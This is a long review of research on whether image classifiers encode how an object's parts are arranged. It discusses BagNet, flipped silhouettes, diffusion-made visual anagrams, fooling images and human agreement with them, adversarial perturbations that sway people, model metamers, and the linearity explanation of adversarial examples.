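If a network only adds up evidence from separate parts of an image, covering several squares together lowers the class score by exactly the sum of the drops from covering each one alone. This would not generally hold for a network that detects whether two wheels have a frame between them, because the wheels would matter less once the frame was covered. In VGG-16, the combined drop closely matched the sum for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. The match was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, so they evidently combine information from distant parts more than VGG-16 does.

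VGG-16 also remained fairly accurate when the parts of an image were drastically rearranged. Brendel and Bethge turned photographs into textures with an algorithm that preserves pooled statistics of a network's hidden activations but scrambles the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures much harder to recognize. However, the algorithm preserves the kind of features that VGG-16 computes, which gives it an advantage over people. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, and researchers don't fully understand why.

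BagNet shows that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, so high accuracy on that benchmark is not evidence that a network uses it. Other networks still might. The 33-pixel BagNet left the right class out of its top five for 12.4% of photographs, compared with 6.7% for the ResNet-50 used in the 2016 synthesis experiments. The ResNet-50 must be using something that BagNet doesn't, either larger parts or the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge conclude only that many ImageNet networks follow a strategy similar to BagNet's "at least in part".

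Shuffling tests on photographs also can't establish whether classifiers learn how an object's parts are arranged. People know how a dog's parts are arranged, yet they lost almost no accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' coarse shuffle. Neither people nor networks need the arrangement when the parts alone identify the object.

### Silhouettes with one half flipped

Silhouettes remove most of the parts that could identify an object on their own, such as eyes and fur. In their 2018 study, Baker and colleagues rearranged silhouettes in a way that kept the local contours but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the network gave the same labels as before. The researchers suggest that networks classify pictures without first separating the object from its background. If so, they would treat an object's outer contour like any other edge in the picture.

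Baker and Elder followed this up in 2022 with a more careful manipulation of animal silhouettes. According to Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, they cut each animal horizontally and flipped the top half from left to right. In one version they left the halves out of line, and in the other, which they called "Frankenstein", they slid the top half until the two outlines met. The Frankenstein version is a single closed shape that keeps nearly every short stretch of the original contour but puts, for example, a bear's head above its hind legs.

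The flip hurt people's recognition far more than the networks', and Baker and Elder concluded that the networks lack people's sensitivity to how parts are arranged. Turning the silhouettes upside down, however, hurt the networks even more than it hurt people. Samet suggests that the networks rely on particular curves at particular places, which inversion disrupts.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object to the stimuli because flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing and plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. In Samet's selection of stimuli, the flip lowered people's accuracy by 23% to 50% for some silhouettes, in a task with nine possible answers. For others the average drop was 1.4%, so a network that ignores the flip in that group is behaving as people do.

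The flip also leaves each half intact, so a network that had learned how a bear's head, neck and back fit together could still recognize them in the flipped half. And because networks recognize ordinary silhouettes much less reliably than people do, their accuracy has less room to fall.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues avoid most of these problems with pairs of pictures built from identical pieces. Arranged one way, 16 square pieces form a wolf, and arranged another way they form an elephant. The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model. It starts from pure noise, and each step works as follows:

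1. The model predicts the noise in the current picture, guided by a text that asks for a wolf.
2. The program rearranges the 16 pieces, and the model predicts the noise again, guided by a text that asks for an elephant.
3. The program puts the second prediction back into the original order, adds it to the first, and removes some of the combined noise.

The picture gradually becomes a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The text prompts specified black paint on a gray background, so color reveals little about which animal is shown. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

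The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ_j 1[ f(x_j) = y_j and f(x′_j) = y′_j ]

Here x_j and x′_j are the two pictures in pair j, y_j and y′_j are the correct answers, and f is the network's choice among the nine categories. The bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would get both answers right for one pair in 81, or 1.2%. A network that processed each piece separately would give both pictures the same answer and score zero, however good it was at recognizing wolf fur or elephant ears.

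Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including DINOv2 and SigLIP. SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, much as CLIP did.

| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | Labels | 41.38% | 2.78% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | Labels | 55.08% | 1.38% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | about 76% | 16.67% |
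| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures and captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained on labels named both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs, while the one trained on captions did so in 56. People saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score, which the paper shows as a line on a graph.

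Rearranging the pieces creates new details where their edges meet, and a network might recognize the wolf from those details alone. The BagNets are a control for this because their squares extend across the edges. If such details were enough, a BagNet could use them, but the best one got only four pairs right. ResNet-50 got 12, which suggests that ordinary training on labels produces some sensitivity to arrangement.

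The control does not rule out a less local strategy. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, and four neighboring pieces could form a wolf's head, which is too large for a BagNet to process at once but well within the range of other networks. A high score therefore shows that a network combines neighboring pieces into something recognizable, but not that it compares the head with the legs.

### Why shape bias and the new score come apart

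Doshi and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had modified in ways that increase shape bias. Some had trained on pictures repainted in random styles, some on adversarial perturbations, and others let only the most active units in each layer pass on their activations. All three methods raised shape bias substantially, but the Configural Shape Score rose slightly or not at all.

A network's shape bias rises when it responds less to texture, even if it has learned nothing new about shape. Such a network may pick "cat" over "elephant" because it detects a pointed ear. The two pictures in an anagram pair contain the same parts, including the ear, in different arrangements. Neither local shapes nor texture can distinguish them, so responding less to texture doesn't help.

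Doshi and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they removed the texture from only the background of cue-conflict images. Shape bias rose across the networks by about as much as it had after training on repainted pictures, although the networks had not changed. Maps of the image regions that mattered most to a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also showed that it often relied on small fragments rather than the whole object.

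The result for adversarial training affects how to interpret the images synthesized from robust classifiers. Either synthesizing the objects in those images requires less knowledge of how parts are arranged than it seems to, or the networks encode the arrangement but don't use it to classify.

Across all 86 networks, the new score correlates at 0.64 with shape bias, which Doshi and colleagues measure in a way that also penalizes networks for naming few shapes correctly. The new score predicts some other abilities better than shape bias does. For example, its correlation with reliance on the object rather than the background is 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

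### Blocking long-range attention

To find out how networks succeed on the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues interfered with DINOv2-B/14 while it classified them. This network divides a picture into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The network's answer depends on a class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches.

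The researchers changed one layer at a time. They either let each patch receive information only from patches one or two steps away, or blocked those patches and allowed the more distant ones. The class token could still receive information from everywhere. Limiting patches to their near neighbors in the middle layers sharply lowered the score and greatly changed the class token, while blocking the near neighbors made little or no difference. Limiting patches to near neighbors had less effect in early and late layers. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

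This experiment shows that DINOv2's answers depend on combining information from different patches, but "distant" patches can be as little as three steps apart, or about 42 pixels, which is less than the width of one puzzle piece. The result therefore doesn't show whether the important connections span a head or the whole animal.

Doshi and colleagues also compared hidden activations, which they could do for networks of any design. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal, through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a very large network that was trained on captions and scored 77.78%, this was true only of the early layers. By the last layer, pictures of the same animal had more similar activations, and sharing pieces made no difference. ResNet-50's activations may still contain a weaker signal about arrangement that such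 comparisons miss.

### Labels, captions and position

The highest scores all came from vision transformers trained on captions or without labels. Doshi and colleagues think the training tasks explain this. DINOv2 learned to match its description of a small crop to a second network's description of a larger crop of the same picture, which rewards it for working out the whole from a part. A caption likewise describes a whole scene. Training without labels alone isn't enough, because MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, did not develop the same shift from parts to whole animals.

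This explanation is plausible, but comparing existing networks can't establish it, because they differ in more than their training task. SigLIP and DINOv2, for example, were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested many models on objects broken into fragments and found that larger models and those trained on more data did better. Most models struggled. When only 35% of the fragments remained, they scored barely above chance, while people still got half right. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, performed almost exactly like people. The amount of data might therefore explain part of the advantage that Doshi and colleagues attribute to the training task.

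The networks were also scored differently. SigLIP chose between text descriptions of the animals, while most of the others answered through the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the researchers then mapped onto the nine categories. This can't explain the whole gap, because EVA-CLIP answered through the ImageNet classes and scored as high as SigLIP. Networks trained on captions may also have seen more paintings than those trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can recognize single anagram pictures, so the unusual style is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

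Transformers trained only on labels are the most important complication. A transformer needs a code for each patch's position in the image. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position and adds it to the patch's description. Other versions encode the offset between two patches, such as "three to the left and one up". Rotary encoding, for example, rotates the numbers describing each patch by an angle that depends on its position, so that a comparison of two patches depends on their offset.

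| ViT-B/16 trained on labels | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|
| Learned code for each position | 23.61% |
| Relative positions | 38.89% |
| Rotary encoding | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary encoding | 48.61% |
| Mixed rotary encoding plus a code for each position | 52.77% |

If the training was otherwise comparable, changing how the network represents position more than doubled the score without captions or other new information about the pictures. This matters more to the dispute about classifiers than SigLIP's success does, because the few-features hypothesis is about what networks learn when trained to assign labels. These networks learned from labels and named both animals in about half the pairs, whereas a network that used only the separate pieces would not have named both in any pair.

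*When Models See Wholes*, a May 2026 conference poster by Doshi, Fel and colleagues, adds that high-scoring networks preserve information about each patch's position into their deeper layers, while the description of what the patch shows draws increasingly on distant patches. The poster also states that transformers trained on labels "fail" the test, which is too strong given the group's own results with rotary encoding.

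No other group seems to have replicated the scores yet. Doshi and colleagues repeated their own test with 1,440 new and old pairs, and the networks' scores correlated at 0.99 with the originals. The ranking is therefore stable for pictures of this kind, but all the pictures come from one diffusion model and show the same nine animals in black paint.

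## How people read the images that fool networks

A fooling image is by definition one that people cannot recognize, but Nguyen and colleagues called theirs "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" based on their own impression, without testing this on people. If they were right, AlexNet labels these images using features that mean nothing to people. If people can guess the labels, at least some of the features that are enough for AlexNet to assign a label are ones people also associate with the object. Neither result would show what else AlexNet has learned about those objects.

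### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight online experiments on five sets of images, with a total of 1,800 participants. In most experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess each answer.

In the simplest experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each image appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one picked at random from its labels for the other 47 images. Participants chose AlexNet's label for the image 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they tended to choose it for 45 of the 48 images.

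People might pick AlexNet's label just by matching colors. Someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob may pick "bagel" only because bagels are that color. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random alternative with AlexNet's own second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Participants still favored AlexNet's first choice, though by a smaller margin. In two more experiments, participants chose from all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and the other said what the picture showed. The results were almost the same, so the agreement did not depend on trying to think like a machine.

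Zhou and Firestone reversed the task for the images that look like static. Participants saw eight of these images together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked which of the eight fit best. They did better than chance on all eight. But these may not be the hardest images of their kind, because the researchers noticed that a very close look reveals a small "object" in each, often near the center.

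The remaining experiments used visible adversarial perturbations. Some altered handwritten digits, and others added a patch of noise to the corner of a photograph. The last set used computer models of objects with misleading surface textures, such as an orange that a network labeled "power drill".

### How strong is the agreement?

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and calculated the average share of images on which participants agreed with it. The two measures give very different impressions:

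| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels, naming the picture | 90% | 10% | 2% |
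| Static-like fooling images | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap is widest in the experiments with 48 labels. There, a participant who matched AlexNet on only two of the 48 images counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on exactly one. For someone guessing blindly, the probability of k matches is

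P(k) = C(48, k) (1/48)^k (47/48)^(48−k)

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to pick k images from 48. This gives a 37.2% chance of one match and about a 26.4% chance of two or more. By Zhou and Firestone's measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would therefore agree with AlexNet. The observed 88% and 90% are far above that, so the agreement is real, but it is also weak. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched AlexNet on half the images.

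Agreement also varied greatly between images. One image looks like its class, a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance, and for at least three quarters of the 48, people's most common answer differed from AlexNet's.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments with harder foils. They offered four labels for each of ten of the patterned images. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". They chose "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as foils because these can also have such a curve. Across the ten images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time with the harder foils, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 49.8% of the time with random foils.

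People evidently see features that fit several labels besides the network's. The network was more than 99% confident with all 999 other labels available, so an orange curve alone can't explain the label. It must also respond to details that people don't notice or don't associate with volcanoes. This makes it risky to identify the cue behind a fooling image by eye, as people do when they attribute the "baseball" label to the red stitching.

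People's agreement with the network's labels also depended on which images they saw. Dujmović and colleagues took five evolved images for each of the ten classes and asked 100 people which looked most and least like the class. New participants agreed with the network's labels well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network's confidence was equal for both. Agreement was no better than chance on static made to fool a network trained on MNIST's digits, or on new static that the researchers made by gradient methods to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. None of the individual images in the AlexNet and ResNet-18 test produced agreement significantly above chance.

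Matching a single network's label is a demanding test for people, because the search selected the images for that network, and other networks often label them differently. Dujmović and colleagues therefore selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way with high confidence. When the alternative labels, or foils, were chosen to compete with the networks' label, two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time, which is below chance. The researchers had picked these foils with the help of 20 people who suggested labels for each image, so the foils were close to people's first impressions. This probably explains why agreement was below chance. With random foils, agreement between people and networks was again well above chance.

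Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments with it. He argued that he and Zhou had set out only to refute the word "totally" in the 2015 description. He wrote that a diet is not totally ineffective if 95% of the people on it lose some weight, however little. He also quoted a message in which Nguyen conceded that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

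For the patterned images, the reanalysis supports Firestone's modest claim that people can often see something of the class in an image, as Nguyen and colleagues had noted of the starfish and the baseball. It does not support the stronger claim that people can generally work out the network's answer, and some kinds of static appear to be as meaningless to people as Nguyen and colleagues assumed in 2015.

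### Perturbations that sway people

Adversarial perturbations of photographs are usually much fainter than the patterns in fooling images, and people tend to dismiss them as noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such perturbations affect people who see a picture only briefly. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because that makes it more likely to work on a system the attacker cannot inspect. They also added a layer to the networks that imitates the human eye's blurring. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, enough for people to notice.

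The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, so that it was equally strong but no longer aligned with the picture. Participants made more mistakes with the perturbation the right way up, although the difference was borderline for the choice between spiders and snakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and number of participants. They estimate that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, an effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

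To test whether people made more mistakes only because the perturbation hid part of the animal, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed toward "dog" when the options were "cat" and "dog". In all three pairs of classes, participants chose the targeted class more than half the time. The perturbation had evidently added something resembling the targeted class, not just made the picture harder to see. With unlimited time, people generally still named the original object.

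Veerabadran and colleagues found that much fainter perturbations influenced people's choices even without a time limit. They showed two copies of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, with 389 people, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but one copy was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. They could not do well on both questions by always picking the clearer copy.

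Across this and three similar pairs of classes, participants chose the predicted copy 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, they still chose it 52% of the time, a small but reliable effect (d = 0.18). A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

### The same answer for different reasons

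A birdwatcher and a small child sort photographs into flamingos and crows. The birdwatcher looks for a bent bill, and the child looks for pink. They may agree on every photograph, so nobody could tell from their answers that they use different features. If someone then adds a photograph of a roseate spoonbill, which is pink but has a flat, straight bill, only the child will call it a flamingo.

Experiments with few options have the same weakness. A person may choose "bagel" because of the blob's color while AlexNet responds to fine details of its edge. Agreement is better evidence of a shared method if the same images are hard or easy for both people and networks. Veerabadran and colleagues measured how strongly each perturbed image swayed people and a network, and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.29 between the two. Noise in people's answers lowers such correlations, but these still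 leave room for large differences.

The experiments suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Perturbations made with a convolutional network and with a transformer both swayed people in the predicted direction, although the two designs process pictures very differently. Similarity to the brain's design is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that people and networks agree. In direct comparisons, participants found the transformer's perturbations more convincing, perhaps because they changed the edges in the picture more.

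### Images that only the network recognizes

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from a natural picture that both people and the network recognize, then looked for other pictures that the network treats as equivalent. They call these model metamers, after the term in vision research for physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow.

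To make a model metamer of a picture x, they chose a layer, recorded its activations h(x), and started with an image x′ of random noise. They then changed the pixels of x′ step by step to minimize

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so an image that matches the original at one layer also matches it at all later layers, including the output. The researchers used no image prior because it would have hidden the differences they were looking for. They kept only images whose activations closely matched the original's and that the network assigned to the same class.

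People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognize because they closely resembled the original pictures. Those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy was near chance. This happened in all ten standard networks the researchers tested, including some trained on very large datasets.

Networks that learned without labels had the same problem, so training on class labels cannot be the only cause. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which raises shape bias, did not help. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognize, as with the images synthesized from robust classifiers. Even so, people still recognized metamers from late layers less well than natural pictures. Penalizing rough, noisy images while generating the metamers also helped, but less.

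Other networks also had trouble recognizing these metamers, and their accuracy on a set of metamers, averaged over many networks, closely tracked people's. Much of what makes a metamer work on its own network is therefore specific to that network, rather than shared by all networks but not by people.

The metamer results are strong evidence that networks treat many images as equivalent that people do not, but they don't show that the late layers lack information about whole objects. Suppose a probe can read from a layer's activations that a bear in a photograph stands on the left. The bear's metamer, which looks like noise, produces almost the same activations, so the probe would give the same answer for it. The layer contains the information in both cases, but its activations do not guarantee that the picture contains a bear.

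In July 2026, Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, approached the same gap from the photograph itself. Instead of a small change that alters the network's answer, Borji searched for a large one that leaves the correct answer y in place:

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

In this test, each photograph had to be changed by at least a set amount. A ResNet-18 kept the right label for small photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, at close to 100% confidence while the objects in them turned into colored noise.

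Borji tested only five people, who made 260 judgments. They recognized 85% of the unaltered photographs and 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The 8% and 83% figures come from just 12 judgments. People did about equally badly when Borji added random noise of the same strength, so their failure is unsurprising, but it is surprising that the network remained confident.

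Borji used CLIP in place of people for pictures from ten ImageNet classes. CLIP correctly named 33% of the most heavily altered pictures, while the ResNet-152 that Borji had targeted still classified all of them correctly. CLIP is only a rough substitute for a person because it also matches some noise to captions, so the claim that people cannot recognize the ImageNet pictures still needs a test with people.

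### What would make the comparison fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that such differences in behavior can mislead. He borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when a particular test calls on that knowledge. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall, and may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

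The distinction resembles the one between what a network encodes and what its answers depend on. A confident "starfish" for an abstract pattern is performance. To infer from it that the network doesn't know how a starfish is built, researchers first have to rule out that the test itself produced the answer. Firestone proposes three ways to make such tests fairer:

- Give the machine people's limits. Elsayed and colleagues did this when they made their networks view pictures through an imitation of the eye.
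- Give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels or a very brief look.
- Adapt the task to each. In one study, people's recognition collapsed suddenly as a patch of a photograph shrank, while networks' accuracy fell gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches for people. When others chose patches for a network, its accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

The limit on labels matters most for fooling images, because a person can say that a pattern looks like a crossword puzzle without believing that it is one. AlexNet's labels don't capture this difference, and Zhou and Firestone put people in a similar position by having them choose labels from a list.

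This explains why AlexNet assigns object labels to the images, but not why its confidence is so high. Zhou and Firestone reply that pooling people's votes and applying a softmax could also produce high confidence. But for most of the 48 images, people's votes were spread fairly evenly over the labels, and the most popular label was usually not AlexNet's. A softmax steep enough to turn such small leads into near certainty would often give the highest confidence to a different label from AlexNet's.

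The limits of human eyesight also do not fully explain why people sometimes disagree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same algorithm made both the images on which people agreed with the network and those on which they disagreed. They see no reason why only the second group should depend on details too fine for people to see.

Another imbalance, which is harder to remove, is that researchers found the fooling images and metamers by searching with full access to a network's outputs or activations, and they can't search a person's visual system in the same way. Nobody knows, then, how many strange images would look like a starfish to one particular person and to no one else. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that some changes to training and design make a network's metamers less specific to that network, so recognition does not seem to require such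 peculiarities. *MAME* (2026) uses people's judgments to guide a search for metamers, which may eventually allow a more even comparison.

A comparison can also score machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls anthropofabulation. In this dispute, that would mean assuming that people always rely on an object's global structure, even though they had little trouble with Burgert and colleagues' coarsely shuffled photographs.

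Some differences between people and networks remain under fair conditions. In Firestone's example, nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same. They performed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape was inside another. People find both tasks trivial. Neither sharper eyesight nor a restricted list of labels can explain the failure, since the only possible answers were "same" and "different". The researchers who ran the test attributed the failure to the networks' feedforward design, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. However, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later reported that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback.

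## Why a network that represents objects can still be fooled

Probes and anagram tests show that some classifiers trained only on labels encode where objects are and, to some extent, how their parts are arranged. Classifiers of the same kinds still give confident labels to pictures that contain no object. These findings are compatible because most classifiers add up evidence for a class rather than requiring every feature the network associates with it. A picture can therefore get a high score even if any one of those features is missing.

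### Fooling images in 2025

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They evolved patterned and static-like images, first with searches as long as the original ones and then with longer ones. They also made a third kind of fooling image, black except for a small share of its pixels. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

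| Fooling images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, original search length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterned, longer search | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, original search length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, longer search | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Nearly black | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Share of pixels changed in the nearly black images | 2.4% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

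At the original search length, AlexNet's median confidence scores were close to those from 2015. A longer search raised its median for static to 99.9%, so AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2015 mostly because the search stopped too soon. The medians don't show that the search was less successful for some classes. For the nearly black images, the average confidence was 75.4% for AlexNet and 79.5% for ResNet-50, but 99.4% for the transformer.

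A network can also give a confident answer when an image has no telltale feature that people can see. The nearly black images contain only a few bright pixels, which do not form any recognizable part of an object. In the 2015 fooling images, people could still point to the stitching on the baseball or the orange of the starfish.

Static fooled the transformer far more easily than it fooled ResNet-50. Yet in Doshi and colleagues' anagram test, a ViT-B/16 trained on labels did somewhat better than ResNet-50. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and the two groups may have tested different trained copies of them. Still, if networks were easy to fool because they had learned little about how parts are arranged, the transformer should have been harder to fool.

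Gupta and colleagues also tried the remedy from 2015, retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. It worked well in one case, where ResNet-50's median confidence in static fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. For patterned images, the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0% for AlexNet and from 79.5% to 75.4% for the transformer, and it rose from 51.6% to 60.1% for ResNet-50. A search three times as long still found new, nearly black images that the retrained networks classified with 97.2% to almost 100% confidence.

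One study concluded that retraining gives no meaningful resilience, but only the last layer was retrained and the rest were frozen. The networks could therefore reweight existing features but not learn new features. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network on the enlarged training set, its confidence in patterned images fell much further.

### A worked example

A small example shows how a classifier can rely on an object's structure in photographs and still give a confident label to static. Suppose that a network calculates its score for "fox" as

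s = −3 + 6g + 0.02 (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀)

The structural feature g is 1 if the picture contains the parts of a fox in the right arrangement, and 0 otherwise. Each weak cue c_i, such as a faint pattern at one place in the picture, is +1 if it favors "fox" and −1 if it counts against it. The network outputs "fox" if s is positive, so the −3 means the other terms must total more than 3. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

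Suppose also that in ordinary photographs each weak cue is as likely to be +1 as −1, independently of the others. The cues then nearly cancel, and the standard deviation of their total contribution is 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.63. They overturn the structural feature only if they contribute 3 in the wrong direction, which happens in about one photograph in a million, but an optimized image can set all of them to +1.

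| Picture | Structure | Weak cues | Score | Confidence in "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph of a fox | +6 | about 0 | +3 | 95% |
| Typical photograph of something else | 0 | about 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Image optimized for "fox" | 0 | +20 | +17 | over 99.99% |
| Fox photograph altered to turn every weak cue against "fox" | +6 | −20 | −17 | under 0.01% |

The network labels the optimized image a fox more confidently than it labels a real fox, although the image has no structure. The search does not have to align all the cues. With 650 in favor and 350 against, they contribute +6, as much as a whole fox does.

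This network encodes a fox's structure by construction and uses it in practically every photograph, but someone who saw only the optimized image might conclude that it had learned nothing about that structure. The image shows that the weak cues are enough to produce the answer "fox", but not which other features the network lacks. A network that gave the 6 points for a patch of red fur instead of for structure would give the optimized image exactly the same score. Telling the two networks apart requires pictures in which the structure changes and everything else stays natural.

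The example proves only that such a network is possible, because it assumes the structural feature that the dispute is about. It may also mislead about real classifiers, partly because cues in photographs are rarely independent, and small correlations add up across 1,000 cues. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of their combined contribution would be about 4.5 instead of 0.63, and they would outweigh the structural feature in about a quarter of photographs.

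Real cues may also favor the right class. If each were +1 in 55% of fox photographs, together they would add +2 on average, and the network would partly rely on them in ordinary use. A real network might not simply add up its evidence. It could count weak cues only when the structure is present, in which case optimizing the weak cues alone would have no effect.

The example fits nearly black images and those that look like static better than it fits the patterned ones. An image with the colors of a starfish probably gets much of its score from a few strong local features, as the few-features hypothesis predicts.

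### Linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation along these lines, in which the pixels themselves are the weak cues. Take a unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight w_i and adds up the results. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest possible rise in its activation is

ε Σ_i |w_i| = ε m n

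where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the total effect grows with their number. AlexNet's input has 154,587 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by one brightness step out of 255, the activation can rise by about 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.015.

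Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear as a whole, are close enough to linear to be fooled, because designers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. To test this, they altered images of handwritten digits from MNIST, computing the changes as if each network were linear. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and a classifier with a single linear layer misclassified 99.9%. As they increased the alteration to one digit, the deep network's class scores changed almost linearly.

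For comparison, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such units also respond poorly to ordinary variation between images, and attempts to train deep RBF networks went badly.

In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues apply the explanation to fooling images. They gave several digit classifiers 10,000 pictures of random noise, without searching for ones that would fool them. The deep network was more than 50% confident in some digit for 98.35% of the pictures, the single-layer classifier for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. They infer that the searches of 2015 were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the regular patterns in those images came from the image generator. However,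 the deep network labeled 45.3% of its false detections "5" and none of them "8". Getting a confident answer for one chosen class is harder than getting one for any class, and they expect the difficulty to increase with the number of classes.

The single-layer classifier is the most useful case for the dispute about structure because its score, unlike BagNet's, depends on arrangement, yet noise still fools it. It has a separate weight for each position, so moving the ink of a "7" changes the score, although it uses arrangement only as a rigid template. Linearity therefore makes a classifier vulnerable whether the evidence it adds up is local or global, and this explanation neither supports nor contradicts the few-features hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues do suggest that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts", but their explanation does not depend on that.

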